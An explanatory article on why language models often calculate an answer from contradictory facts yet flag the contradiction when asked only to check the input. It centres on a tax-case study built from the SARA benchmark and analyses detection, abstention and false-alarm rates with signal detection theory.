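# Why language models catch contradictions when asked to check an input but not when asked to solve it

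## Solving a case and checking its facts

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will often work out an answer from contradictory facts without mentioning the contradiction. The same model will often point it out when asked whether the facts agree. The contrast is easiest to see in a small tax case.

Married couples in the United States can file their income tax jointly or separately for a given year, but not both, and each status has its own rate schedule. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving Versus Verifying*, gave several models the case of Alice and Bob, who married in February 2017. Alice earned $39,212 that year, Bob earned nothing, and they filed separately. On these facts, Alice owes $6,621. The researchers then added the sentence "Alice and Bob file jointly in 2017" without removing the one about separate filing. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model,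 still returned $6,621. In a separate call, they gave it the same text and asked only whether the facts were sufficient and consistent. It returned the label "contradiction" and explained that the facts had the couple filing both ways in the same year.

The two calls used the same model, statute, facts and question about Alice's tax, and differed only in the task. When solving, the model must return the tax due, or "null" if the facts do not settle the amount. When checking the input, it computes nothing and reports only whether the input is sound. Sadowski and Chudziak call this check "verifying", but other researchers use that word for judging answers. *Can Large Multimodal Models Actively Recognize Faulty Inputs?* (2025) uses a less ambiguous term, "input scrutiny", but it tests whether a model raises a conflict without being prompted to look for one.

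### What can be wrong with an input

An input defect is a fault in the facts or the question, not in the model's answer. The simplest kind is a missing fact. When Sadowski and Chudziak replaced Alice's pay with only the statement that she "had income", the text no longer supported any dollar figure, and GPT-5 mini returned null. So the model was able to return null, but it did not do so for the contradiction.

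Joint and separate filing contradict each other directly, and a reader can see this without arithmetic. Other contradictions appear only after some inference. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) includes a mechanics problem in which a beam rests on a bed that can push up on it but cannot pull it down. The stated loads would lift the beam's left end by about 3.5 mm, yet the problem also reports a gauge reading of 2.84 mm downward at that end. A reader has to work out how the beam moves to see that the gauge reading conflicts with the loads, so checking this input properly takes much of the work of solving it.

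Tax cases can also contain apparent contradictions that more information could resolve. For example, a case may describe Alice as having a child but no dependents. Both can be true, because a child counts as a dependent only if it meets tests of age, residency and support, and an adult daughter who supports herself would fail them. Sadowski and Chudziak call such a conflict defeasible. A model that doesn't flag it may be right about the law, even though the scoring counts a miss.

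A question can also have a false premise, meaning that it assumes something untrue. "How much credit does Alice get for her second child?" has a false premise if she has only one. False premises are hard to separate from contradictions, and researchers draw the line in different places. *PremiseSQL* (2026), a test set of 1,800 flawed database questions with their sound originals, counts a question as contradictory if its assumptions conflict with each other or with the structure of the database. *MMPCBench* (2026), which tests models that read images as well as text, uses the term only for mutually exclusive information in the premises of the input. Two studies' scores for "contradictions" can therefore measure rather different things. Both test sets also have a category for missing premises, which in *MMPCBench* includes pictures with about 80% of the visual evidence removed, and another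 for wording too unclear to have a single meaning.

### Checking an answer is a different job

Language models are often better at judging a proposed answer than at producing one. Researchers call this well-known difference the generation-verification gap, and it is easy to confuse with the tax result. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) gives the example that a model may do better on "Is Paris the capital of France?" than on "What is the capital of France?" This is probably partly because the first question requires only a choice between yes and no, while the second requires the model to produce an answer word by word from its whole vocabulary.

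The gap can be large. Suppose two people disagree about the final score of a professional basketball game from 2013, and one of them is right. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, on a low reasoning setting, gave the correct score for games of that period only half the time. Yet it accepted the true score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. Put both claims to it separately and, if the two verdicts are independent, it backs only the person who is right in about 70% of disputes and only the person who is wrong in about 2%. (In the rest it accepts both scores or neither.)

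Davidson and colleagues distinguish three settings: facts, computation and taste. In computation, many problems seem to have solutions that are far easier to check than to find, as with sudoku. In matters of taste, a model may rate a stronger model's prose above its own without being able to write that well.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the idea into a formula. For a model f that produces answers and a model g that judges them (often the same model in both roles),

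gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f).

J(f) is the average score of f's answers, û_g is the mark that g gives each answer, w turns marks into weights, and f[w(û_g)] is f's output after reweighting. If the weights only keep or discard answers, the gap is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all of them. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right, then judges all 100 and keeps 50, of which 40 are right. Accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, so the gap is 20 points. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses a simpler test, in which the gap is positive whenever picking one answer out of several beats producing a single answer. A model may have no gap under either definition. In 2024 Song and colleagues found no gap in small models such as Llama-2 7B on mathematics problems, for nearly every method of judging they tried.

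All of this concerns checking answers, and an input check has no answer to examine. GPT-5.4 could help with the basketball dispute because its training data included information about the game. No model's training data includes how Alice filed, so the input check has to compare the facts with one another. General knowledge helps little beyond the rule that a couple cannot file both jointly and separately.

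Checking the answer might not have caught the tax error either. The figure of $6,621 is correct for a couple who file separately, so a checker that accepted the separate-filing sentence and redid the arithmetic would pass it. *QED* (2026), which describes a system of several models that cooperate to write mathematical proofs, reports a related problem. Models sometimes changed a quantifier or strengthened an assumption, then gave a plausible proof of the altered theorem. Checking each step of such a proof may reveal no error. *QED* also reports that a single checking agent tended to miss critical issues when it had to check both that the problem statement was unchanged and that every step was correct, but it gives no rate.

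Yang and Wang's data suggest that a model can be good at checking solutions and poor at checking problem statements, or the reverse. They gave models worked solutions that each contained one planted wrong step. Separately, they gave models problem statements that each contained a planted defect, with an instruction to check the statement first. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 caught all 21 of the bad solutions but only 16 of the 20 bad statements. The smaller Haiku 4.5 did better on the statements, catching 17 of 20 but only 14 of the 21 bad solutions. The size of the difference means little, because the numbers are small, the items were not matched for difficulty, and the models also had to solve the sound statements. But a high score on finding errors in solutions is weak evidence that a model can find defects in the facts it is given.

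*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that even when checking answers, models correct an error from a user but leave the identical error in their own output. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that this blind spot has an average rate of 64.5% across fourteen open models, and that appending "Wait" cuts it by 89.3%. Many of those models are old by now. And both of the conflicting sentences in Alice's case came from outside the model, so this blind spot can't be the full explanation.

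### Measuring the gap

Four rates describe what a model does in the two tasks, and the first two apply to solving. The abstention rate is the share of defective inputs for which the model returns no answer because the input does not support one. Sadowski and Chudziak count a response as an abstention only if it is null or contains no readable number. They do not count a zero, since some taxpayers owe nothing.

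Answer preservation means giving the defective input the same answer that was correct for the sound version. The tax study counts any answer within 10% of the correct one. GPT-5 mini's $6,621 is a preserved answer because the model responded as if the added sentence were not there. Preservation and abstention rates need not add up to 100%, so low preservation doesn't prove that a model is cautious. The model may have returned some other number, perhaps because it made an arithmetic error or correctly calculated the tax for a couple filing jointly.

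The input check has a detection rate, the share of contradictory inputs that it labels as contradictory, and a false-flag rate, the share of sound inputs to which it wrongly gives the same label. The solve-check gap then compares the two tasks on the same contradictory inputs:

G = D − A,

where D is the detection rate in the check and A is the abstention rate in solving. For GPT-5 mini, D was 77.2% and A was 1.2%, so G was 76.0 percentage points.

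D − A is a lower bound on the share of contradictory inputs that the model labels a "contradiction" in the check but answers with a number in solving. D and A are averages, so the model might abstain on different cases from the ones it flags. But abstentions can account for at most 1.2 points of the flagged cases, so at least 76.0% of the contradictory inputs must have drawn both responses. When A is larger, the bound still holds but leaves more uncertainty about which cases overlap.

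G must be reported alongside the false-flag rate, because a model that flagged a contradiction in every input would have a detection rate of 100% and a large gap, but would be useless. When instructed to check first, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rejected 15 of Yang and Wang's 20 defective statements, but also 8 of the 20 sound ones. A is also imperfect, because a model may return a null either because it detected the conflict or because it found the case hard, and the null doesn't show which.

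### When software reads only the number

Sadowski and Chudziak used structured output, which forces a model's reply into fixed fields, in this case a single field that holds a number or null. This makes scoring unambiguous, since a model cannot earn partial credit by hedging. It also removes the space where a person would note that the form contains a contradiction.

Some of the missing commentary may be in GPT-5 mini's reasoning traces. GPT-5 mini is a reasoning model, which means it was trained to work through a problem in text, called a reasoning trace, before giving its final answer. The tax study did not record these traces, so when the model answered only $6,621, it is unclear whether the conflict came up in its reasoning.

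Software that reads only a number from the model can't tell whether the facts behind it were sound or contradictory. Suppose a tax-preparation service sends each client's facts to a model and enters the resulting number on a tax return. If the model returns null, the process stops and someone phones Alice. If it returns $6,621, the service enters that figure whether her file is sound or contradictory. A warning in prose would help only if something read it. Yang and Wang found replies that described the flaw in an engineering problem but still had the status "solved", so a program reading only the status field would miss the flaw. High accuracy makes this worse in one respect, because people who have seen a system get ordinary cases right have less reason to check the number.

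## The tax experiment

Alice and Bob come from a set of tax problems older than any of the models in the study. Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme introduced the StAtutory Reasoning Assessment (SARA) in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (2020) to test whether a program can apply written law to the facts of a case. They simplified nine sections of the US Internal Revenue Code, covering tax rates, marriage, dependents, deductions, exemptions and employment, so that the sections refer only to one another. For each subsection they wrote one short case where it applies and one where it doesn't, which gave them 276 yes-or-no questions. A law professor checked the cases for coherence and plausibility.

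In another 100 cases, the task is to calculate how much tax someone owes. Holzenberger and colleagues made these by combining random pairs of the yes-or-no cases and resolving the resulting inconsistencies by hand. Years later, Sadowski and Chudziak added new contradictions.

Working out the tax takes several steps. In the original version of Alice's case, she can subtract a standard deduction of $3,000 and two exemptions of $2,000, one for herself and one for Bob, who has no income. That leaves $32,212. The schedule for separate filers charges $2,767.50 plus 28% of everything over $18,450, which comes to $6,621. If the couple filed jointly, the standard deduction would be $6,000, and the remaining $29,212 would all fall in the 15% band, for a tax of $4,382. The filing status therefore changes the answer by about a third. (None of these amounts match current law, because the dataset uses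 older and simplified rules.)

In 2020, Holzenberger and colleagues tested language models on the tax amounts, and the models did about as well as a program that always guessed $11,023. The researchers also wrote a program by hand in Prolog, a logic programming language, and it got every case right, which shows that the cases have definite answers. *LegalBench* (2023), a large collection of legal reasoning tests for language models, included SARA, and Sadowski and Chudziak took their cases from that version.

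SARA cases average about four sentences and 46 words. Two conflicting sentences are much easier to find in 46 words than in a folder of pay slips, letters and old returns. Sadowski and Chudziak acknowledge that the cases are stylised and come from one benchmark covering one body of law. The detection rates could well be lower on real client files, and the study can't show whether the same gap appears with contracts or criminal procedure.

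### How the researchers made the defects

The LegalBench version has 96 tax-amount cases, according to Sadowski and Chudziak's earlier paper, *On Verifiable Legal Reasoning* (2025). The new study uses 91 of them as clean inputs. The researchers made two sets of defective inputs from these, one by removing a necessary number and the other by inserting a contradictory sentence.

GPT-5-nano, a very small OpenAI model, did much of the editing. It first listed the facts in each case and sorted them into numbers, such as Alice's pay, and categories, such as her filing status. Fixed rules then selected the facts to change. For removals, the rules picked a nonzero number that the calculation needed, and GPT-5-nano rewrote the text without it, leaving no blank or placeholder to reveal the omission.

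Each contradicting sentence came from a fixed table that pairs each category with an opposite, such as "files separately" with "files jointly". The sentence went into the case word for word, at least one sentence away from the fact it contradicted and without hedges such as "perhaps". GPT-5-nano edited only the surrounding text. Two of the tested models also come from OpenAI and might have handled text from a related model more easily. The fixed sentences limit any such advantage, and neither OpenAI model scored highest in the input check.

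Automated checks confirmed that each removed number was gone and that each contradictory sentence was there in full. The researchers then reviewed every case by hand. They kept 78 of the 91 possible removals and dropped the rest because the remaining facts still determined the answer, for example where the only numbers available were zeros.

A contradiction passed the review if the new sentence directly negated a stated fact, both sentences were in the text, and the conflict mattered to the calculation. A further review removed eight cases where the two sentences did not conflict. Some only restated the original fact, such as "does not file jointly" next to "files separately". Others described a widow as not married, which is true. This left 108 contradictory inputs: 49 about marital status, 38 about filing status and 21 about dependents.

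Those 108 inputs come from 59 of the original cases, each of which supplied between one and five. They are less informative than 108 unrelated cases would be, because a model's difficulty with one family's situation may affect several of its results.

### The two prompts

Every case had the same two tasks as Alice's. The solving prompt, which allowed only a number or null as the answer, also instructed the model to act as an expert tax attorney.

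In the input check, the model had to choose one of three labels:

- "none", if the input was sound
- "missing", if it lacked a required fact
- "contradiction", if two facts conflicted

Each model solved all 277 inputs three times, and the researchers also ran the check three times. The rates below are averages over the three runs. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero where the provider allowed it. Repeating the runs shows how stable a model is on these cases, but gives little evidence of how it would do on new ones.

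### Six models, now a generation behind

The researchers tested GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, Qwen3.7-Plus from Alibaba and Kimi K2.5 from Moonshot. They used each model's default settings, under which GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer directly and the other four write a reasoning trace before answering.

By late 2026 most of these models had newer replacements. Anthropic released Sonnet 5 in June, and *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) describes it as a substantial improvement on Sonnet 4.6 in reasoning and other areas. In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which its *Announcements* lists among the company's most capable models. OpenAI presented two new models that month in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup on the technology blog TecAdmin, also lists Gemini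 4 Carbon from Google and Qwen4-Max from Alibaba.

Sadowski and Chudziak tested none of these, so their rates describe an older generation. The four models that reason before answering are probably the better guide to current models, because answering without reasoning is becoming less common. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers who ran earlier models with reasoning at "none" or "minimal" to use "low" instead, and TecAdmin reports that users can't turn reasoning off in Fable 5.2.

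### What the models did when solving

The table gives the percentage of inputs in each group. Clean accuracy is the share of sound cases in which the model's answer was within 10% of the correct amount, the same band the study uses for preservation.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Number removed: abstention | Number removed: preservation | Contradiction: abstention | Contradiction: preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
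| GPT-5 mini | 96.7 | 64.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 93.4 | 27.4 | 0.9 | 14.8 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6 | 92.3 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 76.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89.4 | 67.5 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.7 | 59.8 | 1.3 | 7.4 | 22.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.9 | 85.0 | 0.0 | 43.2 | 7.4 |

The four accurate models rarely returned null for a contradiction, and Kimi K2.5 never did. On most contradictory inputs, they gave the answer to the version without the contradiction, as GPT-5 mini did with Alice's $6,621.

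On the remaining 24% or so of the contradictory inputs, GPT-5 mini gave some other number. Its answer fell outside the 10% band on only 3.3% of the clean cases, so the inserted sentence probably changed its answer fairly often. In Alice's case, a model that followed the new sentence and ignored the old one would return $4,382. The published rates don't separate answers like this from ordinary mistakes.

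The 10% band also makes preservation a slightly imprecise measure. Suppose the inserted sentence removes a dependent and the $2,000 exemption that comes with it. At a 28% rate this adds $560 to the tax, which is less than 10% of any bill above $5,600. A model could therefore follow the inserted sentence and still count as having preserved the original answer. The band is tighter than the one Holzenberger and colleagues used, which allowed an error of up to 10% or $5,000, whichever was larger. Under that rule, the joint and separate answers for Alice would both have counted as correct.

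Sadowski and Chudziak use inputs with a missing number to show that the models are able to abstain. Three of the four accurate models returned null on 64.5% to 92.3% of these inputs. Qwen3.7-Plus is a weaker example because it abstained on 27.4% of them and 14.8% of the contradictory inputs. It also answered $0 on up to 47% of the inputs with a missing number, and a zero is no safer than any other unsupported figure if software enters it on a tax return.

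The researchers put more weight on preservation, which was at most 1.3% when a number was missing. But without Alice's income, a model could hardly arrive at $6,621 except by luck, so the rate should be near zero for careless and careful models alike.

The same figure is more useful for ruling out memorisation. SARA has been public since 2020, and a model that remembered the answer to Alice's case might return it whatever sentence someone added. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) found signs that many models had seen the dataset. The study asked models to pick the original wording of a SARA item from a list that also contained paraphrases, and corrected for any preference for a position in the list. On a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is always picking the original, GPT-5.2 scored between 67% and 73%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro between 78% and 82%.

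Recognising a case is different from remembering its answer, though. If the models had been recalling answers, they should have produced some even without the income figure, but they almost never did. Kordjamshidi and colleagues also changed the amounts in the cases by up to 30% and recalculated the tax. The share of exactly correct answers fell from 80% to 76% for GPT-5 and from 73% to 65% for GPT-5.2. Memory may raise accuracy on clean inputs somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain why the four accurate models still gave the original answer on 63% to 76% of contradictory inputs.

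### What the same models did in the check

When asked only to check the input, all six models labelled most of the contradictions correctly. The next table gives the solve-check gap G for each model, in percentage points.

| Model | Detection rate (D) | Abstention rate (A) | G = D − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 77.2 | 1.2 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 75.3 | 14.8 | 60.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9 | 4.6 | 75.3 |
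| Kimi K2.5 | 83.0 | 0.0 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 68.5 | 7.4 | 61.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.2 | 43.2 | 34.0 |

The models differ much less in detection than in abstention, so most of the variation in G comes from what they did when solving. Small differences in the first column could easily be chance. If the 108 inputs were unrelated, the 95% margin of error on a detection rate of 77% would be about 8 points, and the real margin is wider because many inputs share a source case. A gap of 60 points or more is far too large to be sampling error. No model called more than 5.5% of the clean inputs contradictory, so the detection rates don't come from flagging everything.

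GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found most of the contradictions without writing any reasoning first. Noticing two incompatible sentences in a short case apparently takes much less work than calculating the tax, which these two models usually got wrong.

### Why the diagnosis rests on four models

Sadowski and Chudziak base their main claim, that models keep calculating despite contradictions they can detect, on the four accurate models, because a model can preserve a correct answer only if it gave one originally. Suppose a model wrongly gives $5,000 for Alice's original case and gives $5,000 again after the researchers insert the contradiction. It has ignored the new sentence, but its answer doesn't count as preserved because it is not within 10% of $6,621.

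This could hide much of the same behaviour in GPT-5.2. Its preservation rate is 22.5%, compared with 74.7% for GPT-5 mini, but as a share of each model's clean accuracy the two rates are almost the same, at about 76% and 77%. The comparison is rough because the contradictory inputs come from only 59 of the 91 clean cases.

GPT-5.2's poor accuracy probably has more to do with the set-up than with the model's ability. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* explains that the model's default reasoning setting is "none", and advises developers who use that setting to ask the model to outline its steps before answering. The tax study left no room for an outline, because the reply had to be one number or null. The model came within 1% of the right amount in only 6.6% of the clean cases. With reasoning set to "medium", the same model gave exactly correct answers 72.9% of the time in tests by Kordjamshidi and colleagues.

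Other results on SARA also show how much written working helps. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, compared DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, with DeepSeek-R1, which was built from the same base but has extra training in step-by-step reasoning. On the 100 tax-amount cases, the chat model got 22 exactly right and the reasoning model got 74. GPT-4.1, another chat model without that training, got 48.

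Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained on 43.2% of the contradictory inputs. Sadowski and Chudziak attribute this to general uncertainty rather than recognition of the conflict. They point out that when the model did give a number, its median error was about the same on contradictory inputs (28%) as on clean ones (27%). But those errors come only from the cases the model answered, so they can't show why it declined to answer the others.

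Other figures in the study suggest that the contradictions contributed to the abstentions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained on 16.5% of the clean cases, and its rate more than doubled when the input contained a contradiction. The cases to which a contradiction could be added may have been harder to begin with, which would explain some of the rise.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned null on 43.2% of the contradictory inputs when solving and reported a contradiction on 77.2% when checking. It did at least one of these on 78.4% of the inputs, so it must have done both on about 42.0% (43.2 + 77.2 − 78.4). It therefore flagged about 97% of the inputs on which it returned null, compared with the roughly 77% expected if its nulls had nothing to do with the contradictions. The same calculation for GPT-5.2 gives 70%, very close to its detection rate of 68.5%, so there is no sign of a connection for that model.

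Claude's smaller gap may therefore reflect both some real caution about contradictions and nulls caused by difficulty with the arithmetic. The study can't directly separate the two. A run with reasoning switched on would help, because the model would get more of the clean cases right and be less likely to abstain on them.

### Missing numbers and conflicting categories

Another weakness of the comparison between missing facts and contradictions is that every removed fact was a number and every contradicted fact was a category. GPT-5 mini abstained on 64.5% of the cases with missing facts and 1.2% of those with contradictions, but the difference could come from the kind of defect, the kind of fact, or both.

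Sadowski and Chudziak had practical reasons for this choice. A reader can often work out a missing category from the rest of the case, so removing it may not create a real defect. If a case gives two conflicting numbers, the second can look like a correction or an estimate. In SARA it could also be a second payment, since the dataset treats a person's gross income as the sum of everything they receive. If one sentence said Alice was paid $39,212 and another said she was paid $45,000, a model could reasonably add them and tax her on $84,212.

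The choice makes each defect clearer, but it leaves out the cases needed to tell the two effects apart. One such case would remove a filing status that can't be inferred from the rest of the text. Another would state that Alice's total income for 2017 was $39,212 and later that it was $45,000. If models abstained on conflicting totals about as often as on missing ones, the important difference would be between numbers and categories. If they picked one total and carried on, there would be stronger evidence that contradictions are a separate weakness.

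This problem doesn't affect G, because the kind of fact is the same on each side of the subtraction.

### What changed between solving and checking

G has a different problem, which is that the two prompts differ in three ways:

1. The solving prompt asks for a calculation. The check tells the model not to compute anything.
2. The check asks whether the facts are consistent. The solving prompt doesn't mention consistency and only offers null for an answer that the facts don't determine.
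3. The check has an answer labelled "contradiction". In solving, a model that notices a conflict has to express it as null, which is also the answer for a missing fact.

Any of these could produce part of the gap. Calculating the tax might draw the model's attention away from the conflict. The word "consistent" might prompt it to compare sentences it otherwise wouldn't. The label could matter even if the model had already detected the conflict, because null is an odd reply if the model treats one of the sentences as a correction and the tax as still clear.

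The study's two prompts differ in three ways, and combining those differences gives eight possible prompts. A useful third prompt would ask for Alice's tax as before but add a sentence telling the model to return null if any facts conflict. If GPT-5 mini then abstained on most of the contradictory inputs, having to calculate the tax could not be the main obstacle to catching contradictions. Another version could keep the original instructions but let the answer field accept either a number or the word "contradiction". The researchers also suggest recording the reasoning traces, which they did not do in this study.

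## Does the check detect contradictions or only object more often?

GPT-5 mini's solve-check gap of 76 points means that it objects to contradictory inputs far more often when checking than when solving. This doesn't show that checking makes the model better at telling contradictory inputs from sound ones, because an instruction to look for faults could make a model more likely to object to any case, including Alice's original one, which is sound. To find out, researchers have to give the model sound cases under the same instruction and count how often it objects.

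### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, distinguishes better detection from a greater tendency to object. It assumes that every case produces some signal of conflict inside the model, that this signal is stronger on average for contradictory cases, and that the model objects when the signal passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the model object more often to both contradictory and sound cases. Better detection means that the signals for the two groups are further apart.

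The sensitivity index d′ ("d-prime") measures that distance:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The hit rate is the share of faulty cases to which the model objects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases to which it objects. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) = 0, z(84%) ≈ 1 and z(16%) ≈ −1. Sensitivity, d′, is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate). A model that objects to 84% of faulty cases and 50% of sound ones has a d′ of about 1, and so does a model that objects to 50% and 16%. Both are equally good at telling faulty cases from sound ones, but the second has a higher threshold for objecting. A model that objects to both groups equally often has a d′ of 0, however many faults it appears to catch.

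For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sadowski and Chudziak published all four of the rates needed. (The values of d′ here and further on are arithmetic on published rates, not figures from the studies.)

| Task and objection | Contradictory inputs | Clean inputs | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving: returns null | 43.2% | 16.5% | −0.171 − (−0.974) ≈ 0.80 |
| Checking: answers "contradiction" | 77.2% | 4.4% | 0.745 − (−1.706) ≈ 2.45 |

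A lower threshold can't account for this difference. If d′ had stayed at 0.8 and Claude had only lowered its threshold for objecting, it would have had to flag about 48% of the clean cases to catch 77.2% of the contradictions. It flagged 4.4% of them (four of 91).

Both values are rough. Not every clean case has a contradictory version, so the two groups may differ in difficulty as well as consistency. Nulls caused by hard arithmetic would also lower d′ in solving, even if the model detected every contradiction.

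### Models that almost never abstain

This comparison doesn't work for GPT-5 mini, which returned null on 1.2% of the contradictory inputs and none of the clean ones, because the z-score of 0% is minus infinity. A common correction is to replace the zero with half a response. This gives a d′ of about 0.3 when calculated out of 91 responses and about 0.65 out of the 273 responses in all three runs, so the result depends more on the correction than on the model.

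The check shows that GPT-5 mini can tell contradictory cases from sound ones. It flagged 77.2% of the contradictions and 5.5% of the clean cases, for a d′ of 2.3. It might even be as sensitive when solving. With the same sensitivity, a threshold so high that only 1.2% of the contradictions passed it would let through practically no clean cases, and none did pass when it was solving. So we can't tell from its nulls whether it distinguishes the two less well when solving than when checking.

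*RPCBench* (2026) gives an example of models with good sensitivity and a high threshold. It tested 11 models on 400 pairs of requests for recommendations that differed only in one flawed premise, without prompting the models to look for faults. The models identified the flaw in 49.45% of their responses to flawed requests and wrongly reported one in 0.55% of their responses to sound requests, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.5. With the same sensitivity, a threshold low enough to allow 5% false alarms would catch about 81% of the flaws. So when a model's threshold for objecting is very high, lowering it can by itself greatly increase detection while adding only a few false alarms.

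### Good at contradictions, poor at completeness

The tax check made models object to many more clean inputs, but mostly by calling them incomplete. Across all six models, 80% of the labels on these inputs were "missing" (60% to 98% for individual models) and 2.5% were "contradiction" (0% to 5.5%). The other 17.5% were "none", the correct label.

Sadowski and Chudziak found that the models' justifications named facts that the cases do leave out, such as filing status, itemised deductions, age and blindness. A strict reader could ask for any of these. But the correct answers in SARA depend on a more relaxed convention, in which, for example, a person can see unless the case mentions blindness. The models seem to follow this convention when solving and drop it when asked whether the facts are sufficient.

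The "missing" label was weak evidence that a number was missing. The models used it on 95% to 100% of the inputs from which the researchers had removed a number, but also on 80% of clean inputs, so it was only about 1.2 times as common when a number was missing. The "contradiction" label was about 30 times as common on contradictory inputs (77%) as on clean ones (2.5%). The models also rarely used it on inputs with a missing number (0% to 4.7%), so they were not using it for defects in general.

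The separate labels for "missing" and "contradiction" matter a great deal. If either label counts as an objection, the models objected to 93% of the contradictory inputs and 82.5% of the clean ones, and d′ falls to about 0.5. This figure is approximate because it pools six models with different habits, but it is no better than the 0.8 for Claude's nulls in solving. In the check, a model can put general doubts about a case under "missing" and keep "contradiction" for real conflicts, whereas in solving it has to use null for both.

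### Which contradictions the check finds

The four accurate models flagged 95% to 97% of the conflicts about filing status, 78% to 83% of those about marital status, and 30% to 59% of those about dependents. GPT-5.2 flagged only 6% of the conflicts about dependents. These last rates are imprecise because only 21 inputs had such conflicts. GPT-5 mini's 32%, for example, has a 95% confidence interval from 16% to 53%.

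Sadowski and Chudziak count "no dependents" as contradicting "has a child" because one negates the other in the text. But both can be legally true, and the researchers attribute part of the low detection rate to models that correctly declined to flag the pair. If that is right, a model asked to solve the problem shouldn't return null either. The added sentence would mean only that the child doesn't qualify as a dependent, so the model should recalculate the tax without the exemption.

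The models may instead have overlooked the conflict, and their labels don't show which explanation is right. On the dependents cases they failed to flag, they answered "missing" more often than "none", which could mean that they treated the child's age as missing information. But "missing" was also their usual label for sound cases, so it may not reflect anything specific to the dependents cases.

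A better test would say that Alice's child is six, lives with her all year and relies on her for support, and then add that Alice has no dependents. If detection rose to the level for filing status, legal caution would explain most of the misses. If it stayed near 30%, the models would be failing to notice this kind of contradiction.

Dependents make up under a fifth of the contradictory inputs but roughly half of the accurate models' misses. Excluding them raises those models' detection rates from 75–83% to 86–89%.

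### Checkers often miss omissions

The tax check reported too many missing facts, but models that check reasoning tend to overlook missing steps. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, started with sound chains of reasoning about whether the behaviour in a picture and a short description was morally acceptable, then removed an important sentence, negated one, or inserted an invented detail. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to say whether each chain contained an error. They caught 70% to 94% of the contradictions but only 30% to 68% of the omissions.

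Repeating the question didn't help the checker much with omissions. In a smaller test with 50 chains of each kind and five calls per chain, it caught the contradictions every time. It caught omissions in 28.4% of calls and missed 58% of them in all five calls. People also had more trouble with omissions. In a parallel study, 800 participants flagged 69% of the contradictory chains, 39% of those with omissions and 15.5% of the sound ones.

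Park and colleagues also compared three checker prompts and measured false alarms for each, which makes it possible to separate how well the checker detects contradictions from how readily it objects.

| Prompt | Sound chains flagged | Omissions found | d′ for omissions | Contradictions found | d′ for contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether there is an error | 20% | 31% | 0.3 | 75% | 1.5 |
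| Defines the three kinds of error | 20% | 79% | 1.6 | 98% | 2.9 |
| Also asks for missing premises | 50% | 90% | 1.3 | 82% | 0.9 |

Defining the kinds of error helped the checker find many more omissions with no increase in false alarms. The extra instruction to look for missing premises raised the detection of omissions again, from 79% to 90%, but the checker now flagged half of the sound chains. Its sensitivity therefore fell, which a comparison of omission detection alone would have missed.

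In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) tested four open models with roughly 2 to 26 billion parameters as judges of worked solutions. Each model judged whether the answer followed in solutions that were intact, lacked a required step, or contained an invented supporting fact. The models passed 78% to 99% of the solutions with a deleted step and rejected at most 3.3% of the intact ones.

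The judges may be better than these pass rates suggest. If a solution finds that there are 12 pens and then gives their total cost as $24, a reader can work out the missing price of $2 each. Madiraju points out that passing such a solution is defensible, because the question was whether the answer followed, not whether every step was there. One of the small models also answered "valid" to 148 of 150 items, so its results are almost no evidence of what it can detect.

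The clearest comparison comes from the largest judge, which rejected 29.3% of the solutions with an invented fact, 4.7% of those with a deleted step and 2.0% of the intact ones. Its d′ was about 1.5 for invented facts and 0.4 for deleted steps. Madiraju suggests that an inserted claim is visible in one place, whereas a judge can notice a missing step only by reconstructing the intended solution. The tax cases fit this account fairly well. Both sides of a filing conflict appear in the text, but to decide whether a fact is missing, a model has to work out what the calculation needs.

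### Detection rates without sound controls

Some studies outside tax report false alarms, and their results justify the worry about indiscriminate objections. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested five small open models of an older generation on questions that real people had asked on Reddit, half of which rested on a false assumption. Prompting a model to check the premises led it to contest 57% of the sound ones. Wagner also ranked the questions by the models' own ratings of whether each premise was sound. The best model scored 0.67 on this test, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That corresponds to a d′ of about 0.6, far below the 2.45 for Claude in the tax check. The newer models in the tax study had an easier task, though, because their input contained both conflicting facts, whereas a model can catch a false assumption about the world only if it already knows the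 relevant facts.

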